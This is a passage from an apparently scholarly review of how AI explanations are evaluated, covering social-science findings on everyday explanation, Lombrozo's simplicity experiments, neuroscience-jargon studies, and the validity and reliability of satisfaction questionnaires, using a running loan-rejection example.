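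The account also assumes a cooperative speaker who knows the true causes, and most explanation methods cannot guarantee that. Listeners draw conclusions from what such a speaker leaves out. In another of the paper's examples, a man arrives late to meet a friend whose birthday he forgot the week before. When he asks why the friend is angry, the friend says it is because he was late. The man already knew that this was one cause, but he can now infer that the forgotten birthday was not another. If the bank's letter mentions only Bob's debts, Bob may likewise infer that nothing else counted against him. He will be wrong if other factors did and the software printed only the highest-scoring one.

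### Explanations owed to people, and understanding for its own sake

All of these measures assess how useful an explanation is, but some people think giving one can also be an obligation. Hullman and colleagues note that lenders must by law give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the rejection. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's post argued that subjecting someone to an unexplained algorithm is at least a minor violation of "respect for persons", one of the principles in the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics. An explanation might lessen that harm.

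The same reader imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against a physics degree because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the physics department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. The explanation has then made her decision worse by the measure the system was built to minimise, her regret, but it has also given her a reason to reject that measure in favour of values the system left out. Jessica Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases like this, where the decision problem itself may be wrong.

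If the bank owes Bob an explanation, it still owes him one when the measured value is zero or negative. The bank also has to compare the explanation with the model and check what applicants understand, because reasons that are false or that Bob can't follow don't fulfil its duty. The reader also suggested asking people whether they feel the system has respected them. That would measure something that decision scores leave out, though Bob might feel respected by a courteous letter that gave him a false reason.

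Moshkovitz and colleagues emphasize action but allow that understanding a model may be a goal in itself. Decision theory can partly accommodate this goal by treating a person's stated beliefs about the model as actions and scoring them for accuracy. Hullman and colleagues consider a developer who uses visual explanations to find out which concepts a model has learned. The developer could be scored on identifying the concepts or on how much the model later improves. They regard both measures as valid but find improvement more convincing, though it is less helpful to a scientist who doesn't plan to improve the model. Scoring understanding also requires someone to choose the questions. If a test on the loan model covered only debts and account ages, a person could get full marks without noticing that the model also responds to religion.

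## What psychology and philosophy say about good explanations

A researcher who knows what an explanation is for must still decide what to include. The bank's letter could give Bob one factor or twelve, compare him with other applicants or discuss only his file, and include or omit percentages. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied how people make such choices when they explain things to each other. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complains that AI researchers have mostly ignored this work.

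Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 250 social science publications in a review he released as a preprint in 2017 and published in a journal in 2019. He argues that most work on explainable AI uses "only the researchers' intuition of what constitutes a 'good' explanation". Doshi-Velez and Kim had criticised much the same habit. Miller also objects that the wrong people are judging explanations, because the engineers who understand a model best are poorly placed to tell what will help a customer who has never seen it.

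Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, had already supported this criticism with a small survey of papers. Their subtitle warns of "inmates running the asylum", a phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper, who argued that programmers in charge of design build software for themselves. They took the 23 articles on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, excluded one because it was a psychology review, and found that 17 of the rest were on topic. Eleven of those 17 cited no behavioural research on explanation, and only one built its method on such research. Of the 14 that had a method to evaluate, four used data from studies of human behaviour.

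The team calls the count only illustrative, and 17 papers can't support much more. It also names Ribeiro and colleagues as an exception. Their well-known 2016 paper cited no psychology of explanation, but they had run a series of experiments to learn how people judged explanations in their own field. That is arguably better than borrowing results about other kinds of explanation. Miller and colleagues reply that many researchers can't do the same, and that existing social science is a sound place for them to start.

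### Four findings about everyday explanation

Miller focuses on everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, and draws four main findings from the literature. One is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their features. Spiders have eight legs, while beetles, bees and flies have six. If a user asks why the program labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the program can answer fully by giving the number of legs, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. But "it has six legs" would not explain why the program labelled a picture a beetle rather than a fly, because both have six.

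Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unstated and expect the listener to guess it. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that just as well. Three foils that Bob might have in mind each call for a different answer. The details here are invented.

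| Bob's question | An answer that fits |
|---|---|
| Why did the bank reject me rather than approve me? | Your debts exceed 40% of your income and your accounts average under 80 months |
| Why did it reject me but approve my neighbour? | Your neighbour's debts are 20% of her income |
| Why did it reject me now but approve me two years ago? | Your debts have risen from 30% of your income to 45% |

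The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish these types of contrast, argue that some why-questions have no foil. Someone who is merely curious may want to know how an event happened without having expected something else to happen. Most of the researchers Miller cites disagree, but an auditor who wants to know how a model works in general might well be asking such a question.

Another finding is that people explain an event by selecting a few of its many causes. The causes of a ball's bounce go back to the Big Bang, but an adult can explain to a child why it stops bouncing without listing them all. According to the research that Miller and colleagues summarise, people tend to choose causes close to the event, but will trace the chain further back to reach a human action or something abnormal. Suppose a clerk typed an extra zero in Bob's debts, which raised his debt ratio and led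 to the rejection. Most people would probably blame the typing error, but a feature attribution would attribute the rejection to the debt ratio, because the method only covers what happens after the data enter the model.

The review's third finding is headed "Probabilities probably don't matter", which overstates it, since Miller adds that truth and likelihood are important. He argues that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless they also hear what causes the regularity. For example, when a user asks the arthropod program how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". A biologist would find this unsatisfying. But for a model that learned from examples, the regularity in the data is a large part of the true cause of its output, and the program has no biological explanation to give.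 Hullman and colleagues' analysis gives another reason for caution about this finding, since knowing the probability that a prediction is correct can improve a decision whether or not anyone finds it satisfying.

Finally, explaining is a social exchange in which the explainer adjusts the content to what the listener already knows. In Miller's example, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. This answer helps the user, but an entomologist wouldn't need it. The program also has to keep track of what it has already told each person. When every viewer gets the same heatmap, viewers have to relate it to what they already know and have been told by themselves.

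### How people judge the explanations they receive

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explanations follow the rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice had set out in 1975. Speakers should say what they believe to be true, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. Because of these rules, Bob may read something into what the bank's letter leaves out. According to Miller and colleagues, Hilton later concluded that when people judge an explanation, its usefulness and relevance can matter more than the probability that the cited cause is true.

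Coherence is another criterion. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that people judge an explanation by how well it fits with the evidence and their other beliefs. His theory also predicts that they prefer explanations that need fewer assumptions. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this prediction in 1993 with stories such as one about Cheryl, who has felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. She might be pregnant, or she might have three separate problems: she has mononucleosis, has stopped exercising and has a virus. Participants rated pregnancy as both the better and the more probable explanation. It is simpler because it is a single cause, and broader because it explains all three symptoms.

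Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that participants in Read and Marcus-Newhall's experiment may have cared only about probability. Three separate events rarely coincide, so pregnancy could be the more likely explanation even if it were much rarer than a virus. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how probable each cause was, and in every story the product of the three separate causes' probabilities was lower than the probability of the single cause. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether people value simplicity for its own sake.

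### One disease or two

Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist then at Berkeley, tested separately whether people prefer simpler explanations and whether they prefer more probable ones. In one experiment, 48 participants read about Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots, and chose the "most satisfying" explanation for the symptoms. Each participant saw one of two versions. In the first, one disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one of them. With no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. In the second, two diseases could each explain both symptoms, but one was more common, and 92% chose the more common one.

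The next experiment put simplicity and probability in conflict. Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. For example, 50 might have the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 have the other two. If those two occur independently, about 268 × 280 / 750 = 100 aliens have both, so the two-disease explanation is twice as likely as the single-disease one. Two-thirds of the participants who saw these numbers still chose the single disease.

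Lombrozo compared the choices with those of an ideal reasoner who starts with a bias towards simplicity and then uses the frequencies correctly. The results fitted a bias of about four to one:

odds of choosing one disease ≈ 4 × *P*(one disease) / *P*(two diseases)

In a third experiment, 108 participants watched slides of individual aliens with and without each disease instead of reading the totals. The predictions in the column below come from applying the fourfold bias to each ratio.

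| Probability of one disease : two diseases | Predicted share choosing one | Chose one after reading totals | Chose one after watching slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 : 10 | 78% | 89% | 59% |
| 1 : 2 | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 : 10 | 29% | 39% | 41% |

Each participant made only one choice, so the fourfold bias describes the group. The percentages could be similar if some participants multiplied the frequencies and others ignored them. Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the main reason for the bias. In the second experiment, 69% of participants solved a separate problem that required the same multiplication, but they were hardly more likely than the rest to choose the two diseases.

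Some participants who saw the slides also overestimated how common the single disease was. It affected about 7% of the aliens. Lombrozo asked participants afterwards how common each disease was. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, those who had still chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while the others estimated 8%. Lombrozo argues that people first settled on the simple explanation and then misremembered the evidence as favouring it, since the inflated estimates appeared only where the simple explanation was improbable.

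In the last experiment, she told participants how many aliens had both of the other diseases, so they no longer had to calculate it. The two-disease explanation was one and a half times as likely as the single disease. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same ratio in the second experiment. When she asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one, without giving the combined figure, the share fell to 46%, which was not a statistically significant change. People seem to use simplicity as a substitute for probabilities they don't have, and to stop when they are given the actual figure.

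Other work shows that the preference for simplicity is less general than the alien experiments suggest. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that added an empty label. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults in which the preference for simplicity was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when one cause competed with two to explain a single effect, and it reversed under another arrangement of causes. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, note that simpler explanations often fit the data less well, so a preference for complexity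 can be reasonable.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested how people respond to irrelevant neuroscience in explanations. Unlike simplicity, this feature has no connection with truth. Participants read descriptions of 18 psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this finding was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know the fact. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an added statement that brain scans linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain why the effect occurs.

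The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. The added neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. It lowered the experts' ratings of the good explanations.

In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the test online with 430 people. Adding neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, but they found no evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among lay people, and several studies that ruled out the extra length as the reason.

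The ratings are as worrying as the effect of the jargon. On a scale from −3 to +3, the good explanations averaged 0.89 and the bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Ratings varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations, so a study that used only one or two findings could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

The equivalent for Bob would be adding a sentence such as "The network's attention layers assigned a high weight to your debt profile" to a letter that already mentions his debts. The neuroscience experiments don't show that Bob would be misled by it, but they are a good reason to check. They also aren't evidence that heatmaps convince people because they are pictures. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure" (2015)* points out that Weisberg and colleagues did not test brain images, and finds little support for the popular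 claim that such images are unusually persuasive.

### Is the feeling of understanding any guide to truth?

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues that satisfaction doesn't usually accompany a true explanation, which weakens the case for using satisfaction ratings. When an explanation feels right, people take the feeling as a sign that they have understood and stop looking for alternatives. Trout regards this feeling as a kind of confidence and attributes much of it to two well-known biases.

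Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how well they predicted an outcome once they know it. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, or lower ones to events they believed had not. People nearly always hear an explanation after the event, so they can make the same mistake. A loan officer who sees "rejected" next to a debt ratio of 45% may wrongly feel that she could have predicted the rejection.

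The other bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 study that Trout cites, people named the more frequent of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, or 99% certainty, they were right 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85 to 90% of the time.

Trout adds examples from the history of science. Galen was satisfied that black bile caused melancholy, and Ptolemy was sure that the earth lay at the centre of the universe. Darwin also found his theory satisfying, and he was right. The feeling was similar in each case, and the cases differ only in whether the theory was true.

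The experiments concern remembered forecasts and factual questions, and Trout assumes that their results also apply to answers to why-questions. He also says that people have had more false experiences of understanding than genuine ones, but a list of famous errors cannot show how often such experiences are false. His narrower claim, that the feeling of understanding alone is not enough, does not depend on either assumption. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding (2009)* discusses psychological experiments by Frank Keil and others that support this claim by suggesting that people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things.

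de Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, replied that Trout was wrong to dismiss understanding as irrelevant to knowledge. Henk de Regt defends a pragmatic notion of understanding, which depends on scientists' skills and on whether they find a theory intelligible enough to use. Trout answered that he had never dismissed genuine understanding, only the counterfeit kind. The dispute matters less for user studies than it might seem. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* observes that both philosophers identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. On either view, a researcher should give participants a test instead of asking how well they feel they have understood.

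### Turning the findings into measures

Miller and colleagues proposed that AI researchers adopt simplicity, generality and coherence as objective criteria, and suggested Grice's maxims as another set. Such measures are now common. For example, Nauta and colleagues classify evaluations of AI explanations using twelve properties, including contrastivity, compactness and coherence with prior knowledge. Each measure reflects part of the psychological finding behind it but omits something that made the finding plausible.

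Contrastivity is often measured by checking that explanations of different outputs differ. In the arthropod example, the heatmap for "spider" should differ from the one for "beetle". A method that fails this check has a serious fault. But two heatmaps can differ without either showing that the number of legs decided between spider and beetle, and even two random heatmaps would differ. The check also does not account for the person's foil, the alternative they have in mind. A counterfactual can show Bob what would have led to approval, but he may want to know why his neighbour got a loan and he didn't.

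Compactness usually means size, such as the number of features, rules or highlighted words. Lombrozo counted causes, and only compared explanations that covered the same symptoms, whereas a one-feature explanation of a ten-feature model is shorter because it leaves out most of what the model used. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) distinguishes the number of causes in an explanation from the number left unexplained, and later work treats the second as the kind of simplicity people favour. If high debts and missed payments both counted against Bob, and resulted from losing his job, mentioning the job would make the explanation longer but leave one unexplained cause instead of two. The explanation would score worse on word count, though Bob would probably find it clearer. It would also mix facts about Bob's life with facts about a model that may have no record of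 his job.

Coherence with prior knowledge loses the most when it is turned into a measure. In Thagard's theory, evidence can count against a belief and eventually overturn it. A typical measure instead scores how much the explanation overlaps with something fixed, such as the regions that experts marked on an image. Explanations can therefore score well for agreeing with experts even when the model doesn't. If scored against a loan officer's beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's written reasons about debt would do well, while an honest mention of religion would do badly.

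People's existing beliefs can affect how they rate an explanation. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave participants a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. Participants thought the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive if the result supported their beliefs, but rated the same study poorly if it contradicted them. An explanation that reveals a fault in a model is likely to contradict what someone believed about the model, so people may give it low ratings when it is most valuable.

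### What people accept and what they should accept

All these experiments show which explanations people accept, but an evaluator needs to know which ones they should accept. More experiments of the same kind cannot answer that, because even if 90% of applicants are satisfied with a one-sentence reason, the reason could still be false.

Lombrozo set the disease frequencies herself, so she could show that some participants were wrong about how common a disease was. Weisberg and colleagues could call an explanation bad because it was circular, regardless of how participants rated it. Both used standards independent of the participants' judgements, with Lombrozo relying on probability and Weisberg and colleagues on logic. For AI explanations, the independent standards are what the model actually did and how well people perform the task they need the explanation for.

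Miller writes that if the goal is to generate trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than telling them its true cause. A less likely but more convincing explanation might be better if it leads them to act in some positive way. He recognises that the explainer and the listener then have different goals. Bob's bank would like him to accept the refusal quietly, while Bob would like to know whether it was a mistake. Researchers who measure acceptance implicitly adopt the bank's goal. A letter written to win Bob's acceptance is better described as what Miller calls a "justification", an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how anyone reached it.

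There is still a strong case for using these findings, as long as faithfulness comes first. An output can have many faithful explanations, and a complete one would be unreadable, so someone has to choose what to include. Evidence about foils, relevance and prior knowledge is a better basis for that choice than an engineer's taste. The findings also help predict misunderstandings. For example, if listeners assume that a speaker has mentioned everything important, a letter that lists only the top factor should state that there were others.

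Some of these preferences are also reasonable. Lombrozo notes that complex hypotheses risk fitting accidents in the data and then failing on new cases, which is why statisticians often give simpler ones a higher starting probability. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider a similar justification for the alien case: diseases are rare, so one is generally more likely than two. But these arguments support simplicity only when the true cause is unknown. A researcher who inspects the model and finds that it used nine factors has no reason to think it used only one.

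### Do explanations of people apply to models?

Much of the research Miller draws on concerns how people explain human behaviour. The psychologist Bertram Malle, for example, found that people explain actions by citing beliefs, desires, intentions and traits. De Graaf and Malle, whom Miller cites, argue that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them. Miller and colleagues think Malle's work is especially relevant to systems that plan by representing goals and beliefs explicitly.

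A typical loan model has no desires, so the sentence "It wanted to protect the bank from a bad debt" misdescribes a calculation over debt ratios and account ages. People expect such explanations and may find them satisfying, but that doesn't make the explanations true.

Miller reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why?", which are "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are spherical because of physics and not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are spherical because their designers wanted them to roll. If Bob asks what the rejection was for, the bank can truthfully answer that it built the model to avoid bad debts. If he asks how the rejection came about, the bank has to describe the model's calculation. Explaining the rejection in terms of goals is misleading if it attributes those goals to the model rather than the bank.

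People's habit of explaining an event by one or two causes may not suit AI models. It works for a house fire or a typing error, where one event stands out against a normal background. A neural network may add up thousands of small contributions, none of which stands out, and naming only two of them would give a false impression of how the model works. A researcher can check this by changing the two named inputs and seeing whether the output changes.

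The finding about contrast is more secure because it concerns how people ask questions, not what they ask about. Bob has a foil in mind whether a loan officer or a neural network rejected him. Lombrozo's results don't depend on human action either, since her participants were explaining symptoms. But they were students at an elite university, none of them had to explain a model's output, and preferences may differ between cultures.

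## Asking people to rate explanations

The quickest way to find out which explanations people accept is to ask them. In the forced choice that Doshi-Velez and Kim described, Bob would pick the better of two rejection letters. In a ranking, he would put several letters in order. On an agreement scale, also called a Likert scale, he would mark how far he agrees with statements such as "this explanation is satisfying", usually from 1 to 5. The researcher adds up or averages the answers to these statements, called items, to get a score. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review which found that much of the literature evaluates explanations through questionnaires and interviews about satisfaction.

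People use rating scales differently, so one applicant's 4 may express the same opinion as another's 3. A forced choice avoids this problem, but it only gives a relative result. Even if 80 out of 100 applicants prefer one letter, all 100 may find both letters useless. Ranking five letters gives ten such comparisons, but it doesn't show how much better the first was than the second. An agreement scale gives every explanation its own score, but adding up the answers assumes that the steps between answer options are equal. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) warn in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* that this assumption may be false, although their own questionnaire depends on it.

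### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Researchers still use the satisfaction questionnaire from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. It distinguishes satisfaction, which users judge after working with the system, from an explanation's goodness, which independent researchers judge with a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions.

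The scale has eight items. Users rate how much they agree that they understand from the explanation how the system works, and that the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals. They also rate how much they agree that it shows them how to use the system, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust the system.

Hoffman and colleagues drew up nine candidate items from the psychological literature and took them to a meeting of explainable AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. There, 35 people judged whether each item was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. Such judgements usually go into a content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975:

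CVR = (*n<sub>e</sub>* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

*N* is the number of experts and *n<sub>e</sub>* is the number who consider the item essential. The ratio is 0 if half of the experts consider it essential and 1 if all of them do. Hoffman and colleagues were more lenient and also counted experts who considered an item useful but not essential. The average ratio ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across different groups of experts, and the paper cites 0.50 as the minimum.

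Only three of the 35 experts identified as psychologists, and many were computer scientists. Miller's complaint that the wrong people judge explanations therefore applies to the questionnaire too. The team dropped one item, on whether the explanation contained irrelevant details, because many of the experts found it confusing. It was the only item on which agreement counted against the explanation, so a participant who agrees with everything now gives the explanation a high score.

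Next, eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute used the scale to rate explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. Some explanations were deliberately bad, with sparse or irrelevant details and a few false statements. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. This difference was large but not statistically significant by the usual standard.

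The printed results also contain at least two apparent errors. Eight items worth at most 5 points each cannot add up to more than 40, so the volunteers may have answered all nine original items. The test statistic, 0.455, doesn't match the reported significance level, though 4.55 would. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid. Their test suggests that people can tell a decent explanation from a deliberately bad one, but eight volunteers are too few to show much more, and none rated an explanation of an AI model's output.

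*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) both use the scale to measure satisfaction. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) calls nearly the same statements an "explainability scale", credits them to Nauta and colleagues' framework, and says they measure perceived correctness, completeness and coherence. The same answer could therefore count as satisfaction in one study and as perceived correctness in another.

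### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from the System Usability Scale, ten statements that John Brooke wrote in 1986 for rating user interfaces. They wanted to measure "causability", meaning how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily in a particular setting. Only two of their ten statements mention causes. The others cover topics such as whether users could change the level of detail, needed support, found inconsistencies or received the explanations promptly.

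The score is the sum of the ten answers divided by 50. As an illustration, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated a calculator that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. The doctor's answers added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. The paper reports no other use of the scale.

A score of 0.86 is less high than it sounds, because someone who strongly disagreed with every statement would still score 0.20, and someone neutral throughout would score 0.60. Brooke's scale alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, so a person who agrees with all of them scores in the middle. Holzinger and colleagues made every statement favourable, so a hurried doctor who ticked "agree" ten times would score 0.80, close to the considered rating of 0.86 in the paper.

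The evidence for the scale has grown slowly. Its design favours brevity over validity, according to *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025). In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) translated the scale into Italian and asked 15 experts which items were necessary. They removed the statement that most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, because only about half of the experts thought it necessary. Five students then thought aloud while answering the remaining nine items. Attanasio and Mortezapour caution that nobody has checked whether answers to the Italian version stay stable over time.

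Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, criticise adapting an older scale and relying on the original's validity. They collected 33 items from Hoffman's and Holzinger's questionnaires, added seven about interaction, and merged or removed duplicates until 32 remained. They then had experts rate the items for relevance and clarity and ran a large pilot study, which they regard as strong evidence for the final scale. This procedure is much more careful, but they define the quality of an experience as how far it satisfies a person's need for explanation, so the scale still mainly measures satisfaction.

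### Thirteen statements about fake reviews

User studies often use only a few statements to measure broad qualities, as a recent experiment shows. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews that an AI system had classified as genuine or fake. Each review came with a written explanation from ChatGPT and a version with coloured words. Participants compared the two on 13 statements, using a five-point scale from "much better" for one explanation to "much better" for the other. In the table, +2 is the strongest preference for the written explanation and −2 the strongest for the coloured words.

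| Quality | What participants compared | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Which was easier to understand; which was clearer; which made the AI's decision process more transparent | 1.31 |
| Satisfaction | Which satisfied them more; which met their expectations better | 1.33 |
| Trust | Which increased their trust in the decision; which made them believe the AI was right | 1.22 |
| Decision support | Which helped them decide better; which made them more confident in classifying the review | 1.20 |

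The remaining four statements covered persuasiveness and mental effort, and participants preferred the written explanations on those too.

Participants clearly preferred the written explanations, but it is less clear what else the ratings mean. The study did not measure decisions, so the "decision support" ratings show only whether participants thought they decided better. ChatGPT classified all six reviews correctly, so it was never a mistake to believe it. The same explanations might have been just as convincing if the classifications had been wrong.

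The statement about transparency is the most doubtful. Naveed and colleagues had interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, and instructed ChatGPT to explain its classifications in those terms. They also asked it for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". They did not intend the text to reproduce the classifier's logic, and they did not test whether it was faithful. The coloured words came from a different classifier. The study therefore does not show that participants who felt they could see how the AI reached its decision were right.

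Naveed and colleagues openly say that, like Hullman and colleagues, they don't think an explanation has to be faithful to help people. That view is defensible when the explanation is for a shopper, but not when it is for an auditor.

### Reliable answers about the wrong thing

Researchers judge a questionnaire by its reliability, which is whether its scores are consistent, and its validity, which is whether it measures what the researcher says it measures. If Bob gives the same letter a 5 on Monday and a 2 on Friday, though nothing has changed, his rating is unreliable. Checking for this kind of consistency means asking people twice, which takes more time and money. Most researchers instead ask once and check whether people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others.

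The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form,

α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of items. For five items that correlate at 0.7,

α = (5 × 0.7) / (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 3.5 / 3.8 ≈ 0.92

A Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 is well above the 0.70 that researchers commonly accept, but a long questionnaire can reach a high alpha even when its items are only weakly related. For example, twenty items that correlate with each other at only 0.3 give an alpha of 0.90.

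Readers can also use the formula to check published figures. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.71 between items. Eight items with that correlation would give an alpha of about 0.95, and an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of only 0.43. They may have used the unstandardised formula, which gives a different result when some items vary more than others, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

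Alpha depends only on the number of items and how strongly they correlate, so it cannot show what the items have in common. Suppose the bank asks applicants whether its letter was clear, complete, useful, satisfying and trustworthy. Applicants might agree or disagree with all five statements depending on whether they understood the letter, but their answers could equally depend on whether they found it polite or cold. Both patterns can produce correlations of 0.7 and an alpha of 0.92. In the second case, the bank has reliably measured how much people like its letters rather than whether they understand them.

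In a halo effect, a person's overall impression influences their ratings of every particular quality. Naveed and colleagues looked for this effect in their six short scales. The scales had acceptable alphas, between 0.71 and 0.88, but the estimated correlation was 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability and 0.96 between trust and decision support. The researchers could barely use participants' answers to distinguish the qualities in each pair. They still kept the six scores separate, but warned readers to treat differences between them as provisional.

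Only mental effort had low correlations, of at most 0.35. The reversed wording of its two statements may have lowered them, since these were the only statements for which choosing an explanation meant criticising it. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) similarly found that, across 30 scenarios, ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust largely rose and fell with overall satisfaction.

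The qualities might really be related, since explanations that are easier to understand are often more satisfying. More ratings of the same kind can't show whether they are, because the halo effect would influence those ratings too. The researcher needs a measure that doesn't depend on participants' opinions.

### What evidence would make a quality score valid?

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the social scientists' way of thinking about such problems to computer science. Nobody can observe a construct such as fairness or teaching ability directly, so researchers infer it from things they can observe, and each inference rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach begin with something easier to measure, a person's height. A reading *ĥ* is the true height *h* plus an error:

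*ĥ* = *h* + *ε*

If a ruler reads slightly high as often as slightly low, the errors cancel out and the average of many readings approaches the true height. But on dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more than women. Averaging more profiles doesn't help, because most of the errors are in the same direction.

Adding participants doesn't remove bias from ratings either. Suppose a polite tone adds half a point to every applicant's rating of how well they understood the letter. Surveying 10,000 applicants instead of ten would give the bank a much more precise estimate, but that estimate would still include the extra half point.

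Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) uses their list to examine measures of bias in search rankings, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to the use of language models to grade texts. The table applies the list to a score for "explanation quality".

| Kind of validity | Evidence the score would need |
|---|---|
| Face | The statements look relevant to the people who use the score |
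| Content | The statements cover everything the researcher means by quality |
| Convergent | The score agrees with other measures of the same quality, such as a test of understanding |
| Discriminant | The score doesn't just follow something else, such as politeness or whether the applicant got the loan |
| Predictive | People who give higher scores later do better at something that good explanations should improve |
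| Hypothesis | The score behaves as theory predicts, for example by falling when applicants get a letter about someone else's file |
| Consequential | Choosing explanations by their scores has acceptable effects |

The evidence for existing scales is mostly face and content evidence, which comes from asking experts what they think of the statements. Hoffman and colleagues say they tested discriminant validity, by which they mean that the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. This is closer to hypothesis validity in the table. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that very few studies of how people use computers check whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. Predictive evidence would be the most useful, but the existing evidence is discouraging. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that people's ratings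 of explanations did not predict how well they made decisions with them.

Content validity is a harder problem. If quality includes faithfulness, no choice of statements can cover it, because users' answers only measure plausibility. Ratings lack consequential validity for a related reason. A bank that chose its letters by their ratings would have an incentive to write flattering ones and leave out embarrassing facts.

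Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold conflicting ideas of what it is. They think many disputes about how to measure fairness are really about these ideas. "Explanation quality" seems to be contested in the same way. Naveed and colleagues don't require explanations to be faithful, whereas an auditor would, and a better questionnaire wouldn't settle that disagreement. Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by claiming to measure something narrower, such as satisfaction.

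### Why people overestimate what they understand

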